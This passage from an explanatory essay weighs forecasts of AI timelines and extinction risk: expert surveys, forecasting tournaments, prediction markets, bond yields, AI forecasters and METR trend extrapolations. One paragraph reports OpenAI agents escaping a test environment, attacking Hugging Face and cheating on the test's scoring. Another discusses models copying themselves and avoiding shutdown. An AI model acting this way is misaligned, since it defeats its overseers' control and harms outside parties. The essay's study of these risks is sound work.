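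The same wave included a question about a smaller event, for which forecasts can eventually be scored. The event is an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that the incident, if it happens, will happen by 2031. That makes the overall chance by then about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. They most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

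Such an incident would be limited evidence about the risk of extinction. It would show that AI can do serious harm, which should raise estimates of the larger risk. But some panelists expect a warning event to lead to protective rules before any harm reaches a tenth of humanity, so in their view an early accident could make the worst outcome less likely.

### Two attempts to argue it out

The XPT's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on the probability of extinction from AI, and months of paid attempts to persuade each other did almost nothing to bring them closer. In percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about how fragile the world is rather than about AI.

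In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, in what it calls an adversarial collaboration, where opponents work together to find out exactly why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other people in effective altruism. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

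Both groups estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction or a collapse without recovery, in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% at the start to 20% by the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Even that small change had little to do with the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

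FRI chose participants because they disagreed, so the 20% and 0.12% figures don't measure how common such views are. The project does show where the two groups disagreed. Both expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned, but they differed about what would happen after that. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations.

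Participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds about the risk. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar body would conclude that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown on their own. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

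The sceptics' own numbers show why the expected effect is so small. They gave the METR finding about a 1% chance. If it happened, their estimate of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, they would lower it to about 0.09% if it didn't happen:

(0.01 × 1%) + (0.99 × 0.09%) ≈ 0.1%

So they were 99% confident that they would learn almost nothing. Yet the finding would raise their probability of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. How important a crux looks depends partly on the scale used. In percentage points, this move closes less than one point of a gap of about 25. In log-odds, the scale used for pooling, it closes about two-fifths of the gap, provided that the concerned side stays at 25%.

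Evidence of roughly the kind the sceptics asked for has since appeared. SMARTmania reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to cheat on it. Breaking out of a test meets only part of the crux, which also includes self-copying and avoiding shutdown, but it would be worth asking the same 11 sceptics for their estimates again.

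The two groups came much closer on a different question. The concerned gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to at least one very bad result within the next thousand years, from a list that included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being. This question had both a later deadline and a broader set of outcomes, and we can't tell which change brought the answers together. We therefore can't conclude that the sceptics agree about the danger and merely expect it later. If they thought the risk was the same every year, their 30% would imply about a 2.7% chance of such a result before 2100, more than twenty times the 0.12% they gave to existential catastrophe. They must think that the risk starts late, that most of it consists of milder disasters, or both.

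### Paying people to predict each other

Another approach, reciprocal scoring, pays forecasters without waiting to see whether the event happens. Organisers split people into two groups that don't confer, ask both for the chance of extinction, and pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. Someone who expects the other group to study the evidence honestly has a good reason to do the same, because their best estimate of the truth is also their best guess at the other group's answer.

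The XPT used a version of this idea. Participants predicted one another's forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute paid bonuses to people who did this accurately and also wrote persuasive explanations. It wanted to test whether this skill, which it calls intersubjective accuracy, is an early sign of reliable long-range forecasting. The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source.

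This could mean that people who judge others well also judge the world well, in which case the low estimates deserve more trust. But the result could also reflect only who was in the majority, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. If most participants give low estimates, those with low estimates will predict the group well without any special insight, while worried participants will guess too high, as they did in the XPT.

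A few lines of algebra show the method's main weakness:

Group A's answer = truth + shared error + A's own error

Group B's answer = truth + shared error + B's own error

Difference between them = A's own error − B's own error

An error that both groups share doesn't lower anyone's score. Suppose the true chance is 1%, but both groups say 5% because they have read the same alarming books. Everyone who says 5% gets a perfect score, while a participant who works out that the answer is 1% and says so loses money.

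Choosing two very different groups would reduce the shared error but give forecasters a reason to hide their own views. If superforecasters have to predict what AI experts will say, and already know that the experts are more worried, their best strategy is to report the experts' opinion instead of their own. Reciprocal scoring works best when each group trusts the other to find the truth, and the two groups don't have that trust on AI risk.

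### What the numbers are worth

Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in ESPAI, told Scientific American that he doubts most respondents do any "careful risk analysis". He would like funders to pay for research that assesses each risk and benefit separately. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objects that the questions cover extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and leave unclear what the AI could do and when. He says such vague ideas draw attention away from more urgent problems.

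Dietterich is surely right about the care respondents take, since nobody can analyse the end of humanity in a questionnaire that takes about 16 minutes. But more time hasn't produced better agreement so far. FRI's 22 participants spent between 25 and 100 hours each, and their groups' final estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150.

Van Erven's point about mechanisms is a stronger objection to the answers than to the question. A person can sensibly estimate the chance that a house will burn down without saying how the fire starts. But an estimate with no mechanism behind it gives others nothing to check, and some of ESPAI's other results suggest that many respondents hadn't worked out how a catastrophe would happen. Researchers rated how likely leading AI systems were to have each of eleven traits in 2043. The only trait with a median rating below "even chance" was taking actions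 to gain power, which Grace and colleagues describe as key to one argument for extinction-level danger. Of the 671 people who answered a question about other people's concerns over future AI risks, about 55% attributed those concerns largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

The answers show that the median estimate doesn't measure how alarmed researchers are. A researcher can believe that most public fears are confused and still give extinction a 5% chance. In the 2024 round, 43% of respondents thought an AI-caused catastrophe deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for the spread of false information, according to Portfolio.

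Grace argues that the survey answers refute the old assurance that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Beyond that, she says, readers should treat the answers as "rough estimates", and it is often better to respond with urgent, dedicated analysis than to act on the exact figures. She and Dietterich agree more about what to do next than their exchange in the press suggests. She also argues that guessing is unavoidable, because a government that speeds up or regulates a technology is already betting on the size of its harms and benefits.

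The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a good measure of what researchers believe, within the limits set by non-response and question wording. Their answers are evidence about the danger itself only if they would have answered differently had the danger been different. Suppose a reader starts with a 2% chance of catastrophe and thinks that answers like these are one and a half times as likely if AI is on course for catastrophe as if it isn't. The reader should then move to about 3%. But if researchers would write 5% or 10% in either case, because that is how people put "unlikely but worrying" into numbers, the reader should stay at 2%.

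LEAP's organisers score the panel on questions that resolve soon. This seems to be an advantage, but nobody has yet found a link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-range risk, so a good record on benchmarks doesn't show that the 2% or the 10% is accurate. In a Bloomberg article published in Greek by Insider.gr, journalists say "nobody knows" whether AI will kill us all and call FRI's polls the best attempt they know of to find out, which is fair praise for the method.

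How precise the estimate needs to be depends on the decision. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% both justify it. If it is worth taking only above 5%, the choice depends on which group is right. One of the sceptics in FRI's project thought that many decisions are of the first kind, and wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policy response because both are far too high.

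## Are forecasting platforms, markets and AI forecasters better guides?

ESPAI pays respondents the same $50 whatever they answer, whereas forecasting websites and betting markets reward people for being right, and bond investors lose money when they misjudge the future. AI systems now make forecasts too. These alternatives to surveys do well on questions that resolve within months, but for questions about HLMI or human extinction, the reward for being right usually comes too late to matter or never comes.

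### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Anyone can register on the forecasting website Metaculus and answer its questions. According to The Decoder, the site scores forecasts and tracks each person's performance, which gives people a reason to come back and update. Metaculus doesn't sample from a defined group of people, so its forecasts of when AI will arrive come from whoever chose to answer.

The community forecast uses each person's latest answer and gives newer answers more weight. The formula in Metaculus's own FAQ numbers the answers from oldest to newest:

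Relative weight of answer *n* = e^√*n*

With 1,800 forecasters, an answer loses half its weight after about 60 more people answer, and the newest 200 answers make up about nine-tenths of the total weight. The forecast can react to news within days, but it mostly reflects far fewer people than the forecaster count shown beside it. For questions about dates, the site averages people's probability curves, much as the ESPAI team does.

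Two questions supply most of the dates that people quote. To count as "weakly general", a single system must do four things:

- pass a Turing test (convince judges in conversation that it is human) at the level of the silver Loebner Prize, a contest that no longer runs
- score 90% on a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to
- beat three-quarters of test-takers on the mathematics part of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
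- learn the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge from less than 100 hours of play

The "first general AI system" has to meet harder conditions. It must pass a two-hour Turing test that uses text, images and audio, with judges who try to expose it as a machine. It must also assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari, average 90% on an exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and solve 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems. Both targets are far easier than HLMI, so an earlier date on Metaculus doesn't by itself contradict ESPAI's date of 2042.

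| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

### Why the easier date moved later

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, even as AI systems improved quickly. ESPAI's dates had been getting earlier, but its latest answers are from December 2024, before that shift began. FRI's LEAP panel is a better comparison because it raised its forecast of AI's impact during roughly the same months.

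Most of the slip comes from the passage of time. In August 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a 25% chance by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030. Suppose forecasters learned nothing over the next eleven months except that no system had met the conditions. They should then drop the probability they had placed on those months and scale up the rest. If F(*t*) is the chance they originally gave to arrival by date *t*, the new 50% date is the one for which:

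F(new date) = F(today) + ½ × [1 − F(today)]

A smooth curve through the three points gives F(today) of about 40% in late July 2026, so the new 50% date is where the old curve reached 70%, in the spring of 2029. The community's actual date was August 2028. It had moved later, but by less than waiting alone would have moved it, so forecasters had become somewhat more optimistic. Waiting has only a small effect on the HLMI date, because ESPAI's respondents put little probability on any single year.

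The conditions may explain some of the delay. In *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, one trader bet against this happening because of Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a single unified system. Laboratories have little reason to teach their best models a 1984 video game, and a model trained on much of the internet has probably seen more than ten SAT exams. The forecast date partly reflects when somebody will bother to run the test, as with the game Angry Birds in ESPAI's list of tasks.

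By late October 2026 the slip had largely reversed, and Metaculus showed a date of September 2027. It also showed a 25% chance of arrival by 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some participants may not have updated their answers, or they may think a suitable system already exists and the site will recognise it later.

In 2023 the community expected weakly general AI by January 2026, about 25 years sooner than it had in early 2020, according to The Decoder. The question was still open in October 2026. Missing one date that was given a 50% chance is weak evidence about calibration, but a 25-year revision in about three years suggests that the early forecasts contained very little information.

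Scoring does little to reward accuracy on questions like these. The question about weakly general AI can stay open until 2200, and participants who care about points can earn them faster on other questions. The incentive is worse for the question of whether humans will be extinct five years after AGI. A participant who cares only about points should say 0%, because nobody would be alive to score a "yes". The 168 people who answered gave extinction a 1% chance.

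Metaculus is more useful for consequences that people will be alive to measure, though few forecasters have answered such questions. Thirty-five forecasters expected the world economy to be growing by 7.4% a year five years after AGI. That is about twice the US growth rate that economists expected for the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid.

### Betting on 2040

On exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A contract trading at 30 cents implies roughly a 30% chance, because anyone who thinks the chance is higher can expect to profit by buying. This works well for events a few weeks away.

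Prediction markets fail to correct mispriced contracts on distant events because traders could earn interest on the money elsewhere. Suppose a contract pays $1 in 2040 if AGI has arrived by then, and the true chance is 50%. At 4% interest, a dollar paid in 14 years is worth 58 cents today, so the contract is worth 29 cents. The opposite contract, which pays if AGI has not arrived, is also worth 29 cents. But the two together always pay $1, so the exchange sells the pair for $1. If "yes" trades at 40 cents, "no" costs 60, and neither is worth buying because both cost more than 29 cents.

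With a true chance *p*, and *D* as today's value of a dollar paid at the end, no informed trader gains by correcting any price between these limits:

Lowest price = *p* × *D*

Highest price = 1 − (1 − *p*) × *D*

In the example, the price can sit anywhere from 29 to 71 cents. Kalshi narrows that range by paying interest on open positions, but interest doesn't solve the other problem, that a winning contract may be worthless because its holder is dead. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives by 2040 and kills everyone, and a 40% chance that it arrives by then and doesn't. Traders care only about the 80% of cases in which they can spend their winnings, and AGI arrives in half of those. Even ignoring interest, the contract would therefore trade at 50 cents, although the chance of AGI by 2040 is 60%. A contract that pays out on extinction would be worth nothing to a buyer, however likely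 extinction was.

Play-money markets don't tie up real money that could earn interest elsewhere, but they give traders less reason to be careful. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses the same conditions as the harder Metaculus question. It showed an expected date of 2036, but had only 23 traders. That date is an average over dates up to 2100, so a minority who expect a very long wait make it later than the 50% date.

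Real-money markets also contain a growing share of AI forecasts. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the start-up FutureSearch gained 6% in about three months by betting $100,000 on Kalshi wherever its AI disagreed with the price. A developer behind a rival, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Reporters tend to hear about the winners, so these cases don't show how a typical AI trader does. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that a co-founder of Preseen expects AI systems to dominate such markets soon. If that happens, market prices will increasingly reflect AI forecasts rather than provide a separate opinion.

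### What interest rates imply

Bond markets are far larger than betting sites and already cover the next thirty years. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that one can read a forecast of transformative AI from real interest rates, meaning what lenders earn after inflation. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know.)

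Their argument starts from people's reasons for saving. Someone who expects to be far richer in twenty years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If many people thought either outcome likely, they would save less and borrow more, and interest rates would have to rise until enough people were willing to lend. A wonderful AI future and a fatal one therefore push rates in the same direction. A standard approximation is:

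Real interest rate ≈ impatience + (*γ* × expected growth) + yearly chance of extinction

Here *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1% and *γ* at 1, economic growth of 1.5% a year gives a real interest rate of 2.5%, and growth of 30% a year gives 31%. Share prices are harder to interpret, because AI could raise companies' profits while higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today.

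The 30-year real rate on US government bonds was about 1.5% when Chow and his colleagues wrote. They concluded that markets weren't expecting transformative AI of either kind within 30 years. The rate was about 2.5% for much of 2025, still far below what explosive growth would require.

This is good evidence against near-certainty, but weak evidence against a moderate chance. If *q* is the chance that money repaid in *T* years will be worth nothing to the lender, because of either abundance or extinction, lenders need this much extra:

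Extra yearly interest = −ln(1 − *q*) ÷ *T*

On a 30-year bond, a 50% chance adds 2.3 percentage points to the yield, which would be hard to miss. A 10% chance adds only 0.35 points, and changes in government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide that. If AI explained the whole one-point rise since early 2023, *q* would have gone up by about a quarter, but large deficits are at least as plausible an explanation.

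Another objection is that people who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which lowers rates. Mistakes in long-term rates may also last, because an investor who is right about 2045 can lose money for two decades before others agree. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term US bond yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Under the theory, yields should have risen if the releases had convinced investors that transformative AI was close.

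Interest rates also reflect the expected economic effects of AI rather than its capabilities. The economists in the 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues expected growth of only 3.5% a year even if AI progress is rapid. By the formula above, certainty about rapid progress would then raise rates by about one percentage point. Investors who share those economists' growth expectations could therefore expect HLMI by 2042 and still accept today's yields.

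### How good AI forecasters are

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which has tested AI systems on questions about future events since 2024. Half the questions come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In October 2025 the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Nine months later, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, built by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

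"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". It means that the remaining gap could be due to chance, which is harder to rule out when the human sample is small. The superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. AI systems answer newer questions, so FRI adjusts the scores for question difficulty. FRI acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

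Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the humans had worked largely alone, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they update their forecasts. The objection is fair, though the company has an interest in the result. But a reader of FRI's 2025 announcement noted that the humans also had an advantage, because the benchmark compares a single AI system with the median of a whole group.

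The more serious problem is that participants can copy market prices. ForecastBench shows them the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting that price unchanged. The table uses FRI's Brier Index, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better.

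| Forecaster, market questions only | Brier Index, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Copies the price it was shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had seen. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for multiple tests, though the superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came close. The baseline models' forecasts added almost no information to the market price. The best systems add some, but much less than their scores suggest.

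Metaculus runs its own comparison of bots and people, with newer human forecasts. Its professional forecasters beat the best bots in every quarterly contest it has reported. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models would pass its general community by April and the professionals by mid-2027. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. When many bots enter, one may well finish first by luck.

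Some stronger claims come from backtesting, in which developers ask a system about past events while trying to hide the outcomes from it. Backtesting can produce thousands of results in an afternoon and is useful for improving a system, but it is poor evidence that the system matches human forecasters, because the answers may have leaked in through the training data or a misdated web page. In 2025 AIA Labs, part of the investment firm Bridgewater, reported a backtested Brier score of 0.108 for its system, against 0.111 for superforecasters. Knowing 3% of the answers in advance would be enough to produce that lead.

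### Whether they can forecast AI

A good record of forecasting elections and interest rates may not carry over to AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd picked the forecasts himself, but his ranking matches the AI results of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

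AI forecasters seem to make the same mistake. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September, though mathematicians have yet to confirm it. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, which works badly when the past rate is a poor guide. Some experts attribute all these misses to one surprise, faster AI progress since 2022, rather than to any special failure, and think forecasters could just as easily be too optimistic about the next few years.

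Forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. In a survey published in February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its expert panel when AI would beat the superforecasters on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. AI reached rough parity five months later. FRI's *How well can large language models predict the future?* had come closer in October 2025, projecting parity for late 2026 by extending a straight line through earlier scores.

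Almost nothing is known about how accurately AI systems forecast events decades away, because the systems haven't existed for long enough. They also have trouble with conditional questions, such as what would happen to employment if AGI arrived by 2030. In an FRI test in about 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. FRI's researchers told Astral Codex Ten that asking a system to assume fast AI progress doesn't help much, because the system just raises all its estimates about AI without working through the consequences.

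### When 241 forecasters share one source

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general extinction question from the 2023 ESPAI, word for word. He ran each model five times at every reasoning setting it had.

| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 1,321 | 241 |
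| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The models' agreement makes the result look more precise than it probably is. Given the spread of the 241 answers, their average would be off by only about 0.3 percentage points if the models' errors were independent. But the models learned from much the same text, including news reports about ESPAI and its results. Surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters came up in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how companies train their models.

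ESPAI's 2024 median was also 10%, but most of the models can't have copied it, because AI Impacts didn't publish that result until September 2026. They could have picked up the 10% from the 2023 question about losing control of AI, or from the many articles that quote a similar number. Loss of control was also the cause given in 88% of the models' answers.

In two of Kauk's findings, the models don't seem to be simply copying. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer kept the same best guess but widened their range, mostly upwards. More capable models might understand the danger better, but companies also train their expensive models differently, and newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones.

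As with the researchers, the answers are evidence only if they depend on the danger itself and not just on what people have written about it. Kauk suggests testing this by training a model without the published estimates and asking it again. Until someone does, a reader who has already taken ESPAI into account should treat the 241 answers as mostly the same evidence.

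## Do trend extrapolation and models forecast better?

The forecasts so far have come from people's opinions, their bets, or programs trained on their writing. Forecasters can instead measure something that changes steadily, fit a curve to it, and work out when it will reach a given level. Such extrapolations do well over short periods, and individual participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament failed to beat them. They are harder to apply to human-level machines, because nobody can measure which level would count as their arrival.

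### From a trend to a date

METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system can complete, is a popular quantity to extrapolate. The usual version requires success only half the time. If the horizon keeps doubling at a fixed rate, then:

Date = today + doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, nearly 14 times as long, so reaching it would take 3.8 doublings. METR's figures from January 2026 give a doubling time of 89 days for the trend since 2024 and 196 days for the trend since 2019. Later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

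| Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | Month-long tasks by | Implied horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | About 340 days | January 2027 | 63 hours |
| Four months | About 465 days | May 2027 | 40 hours |
| 196 days | About 745 days | Early 2028 | 25 hours |

The last column can be checked roughly against new measurements that METR published in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. The four-month trend was about right, while the other two were off by a factor of about 1.6 in opposite directions. This is one success over seven months, and METR changed its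 tasks during that time.

An earlier extrapolation did worse. In August 2025 METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, down from 185 in 2024. Six more months at that rate would have brought the horizon to just under six hours, but Opus 4.6 reached twelve. That error of a factor of two is only one doubling, or about four months of progress at that rate. Greenblatt had also seen reasonable arguments for expecting a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, which would have been far too high.

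### What the calculation leaves out

Few employers would accept a 50% success rate from a worker. When METR required 80% success, GPT-5's time horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong. That is about 5.5 times shorter than its horizon at 50% success, a difference of about 2.5 doublings.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the horizon is about 20 times longer on programming tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check, and two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. The one-month target is also a choice, since a month of work has no special connection with human-level ability. The table shows how much each stricter requirement would delay the four-month forecast.

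| Stricter requirement | Factor | Extra doublings | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success (GPT-5's ratio) | 5.5 | 2.5 | 10 months |
| Typical tasks at AI companies | 2 to 3 | 1 to 1.6 | 4 to 6 months |
| A year of work instead of a month | 12 | 3.6 | 14 months |

If the factors simply multiply, all three requirements together move the date from May 2027 to late 2029. Because growth is exponential, a twelvefold error in the target shifts the date by little more than a year. The date is more sensitive to errors in the doubling time. At 196 days per doubling, the same three requirements would move it from early 2028 to about the start of 2032.

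Measuring the best systems has also become harder. In May METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. Even a perfect measurement would cover only software, whereas high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes surgery and folding laundry.

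### The case against extending the curve

Benchmarks favour work that a computer can mark. Such work is also the easiest to train AI on, so scores may rise much faster than usefulness. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this has already happened. He compares the forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the charts suggest. In OpenAI's data, the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply.

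Other tests support the concern. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. METR's update included tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America.

Naam and Redwood Research agree that real work is harder for AI than METR's tasks, but disagree about whether the gap is growing. Naam sees it widening every month, while Redwood Research sees no rapid growth. A constant gap only delays the date. A growing gap slows the trend itself. If the test horizon doubles every *D* months and the gap between tests and real work doubles every *G* months, then:

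Doubling time on real work = 1 ÷ (1/*D* − 1/*G*)

With *D* at 4 months and *G* at 12, the horizon on real work doubles every 6 months, and the 3.8 doublings take 23 months instead of 15. If *G* were also 4, the horizon on real work would not grow. Naam's figures have the considerable advantage of coming from actual use. But employees may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress, and five months of data from one company are not enough to settle the question.

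### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) was for some years the best-known model of AI timelines. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to predict the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system and when someone could afford it.

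Cotra based her estimates of how much computation training would need on the human brain and its evolution. Her lowest estimate was the computation a brain performs while a child grows up, about 10²⁴ operations, and her highest was the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. The estimates in between were based on training a neural network about as large as the brain. She gave each estimate a weight, then projected falling computing prices, better algorithms and rising budgets. Her forecast for a given year was the share of the total weight that fell on estimates a developer could afford by then.

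The estimates span 17 powers of ten, so the forecast depends heavily on how they are weighted. If affordable computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grew tenfold every two years, it would reach the lowest estimate 34 years before the highest. Cotra's median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had lowered her threshold to AI that could automate AI research and gave more weight to forms of training that need less computation.

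Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in 2021 that the amount of computation the brain uses is weak evidence of how much a machine of a different design would need. Holden Karnofsky, Cotra's colleague, replied that her model was better at setting rough limits on the date than at finding it. That defence is reasonable, but it gives little support to the single year that most readers remembered. Cotra now works at METR, whose measurements do not rely on comparisons with the brain.

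### The AI Futures Project's first model

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. The accompanying model extended METR's trend until AI could replace the best programmers. One version of the curve made each doubling 10% shorter than the one before, which limits the total time for any number of doublings:

*D* + 0.9*D* + 0.81*D* + … = 10*D*

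If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months, regardless of the starting point or target. One critic published a long critique of the model. Eli Lifland, who had worked on it, disagreed about the method but accepted some of the criticisms and promised several changes.

People using the same framework could also reach very different dates. FutureSearch (2025), the forecasting company that helped write the timeline forecast, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

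In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported the delay and quoted the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's earlier dismissal of the scenario as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo".

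The next update, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved in the opposite direction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, shifted his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. One reason for the shift was that he now thought an 80% horizon of one year would be enough, rather than three years. At four months per doubling, that lower requirement alone makes the forecast about six months earlier.

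### Coding speed and revenue

The current model centers on effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better software. More effective compute produces more capable AI, which does more of the research, which raises effective compute further. The forecasters have to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. They came to doubt that they could do this using time horizons, because it is unclear which horizon, if any, would be long enough, so in August 2026 they added two other methods.

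Their preferred one uses coding uplift, the number of times faster that programmers work with AI. A simplified version resembles the METR calculation:

Months left = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

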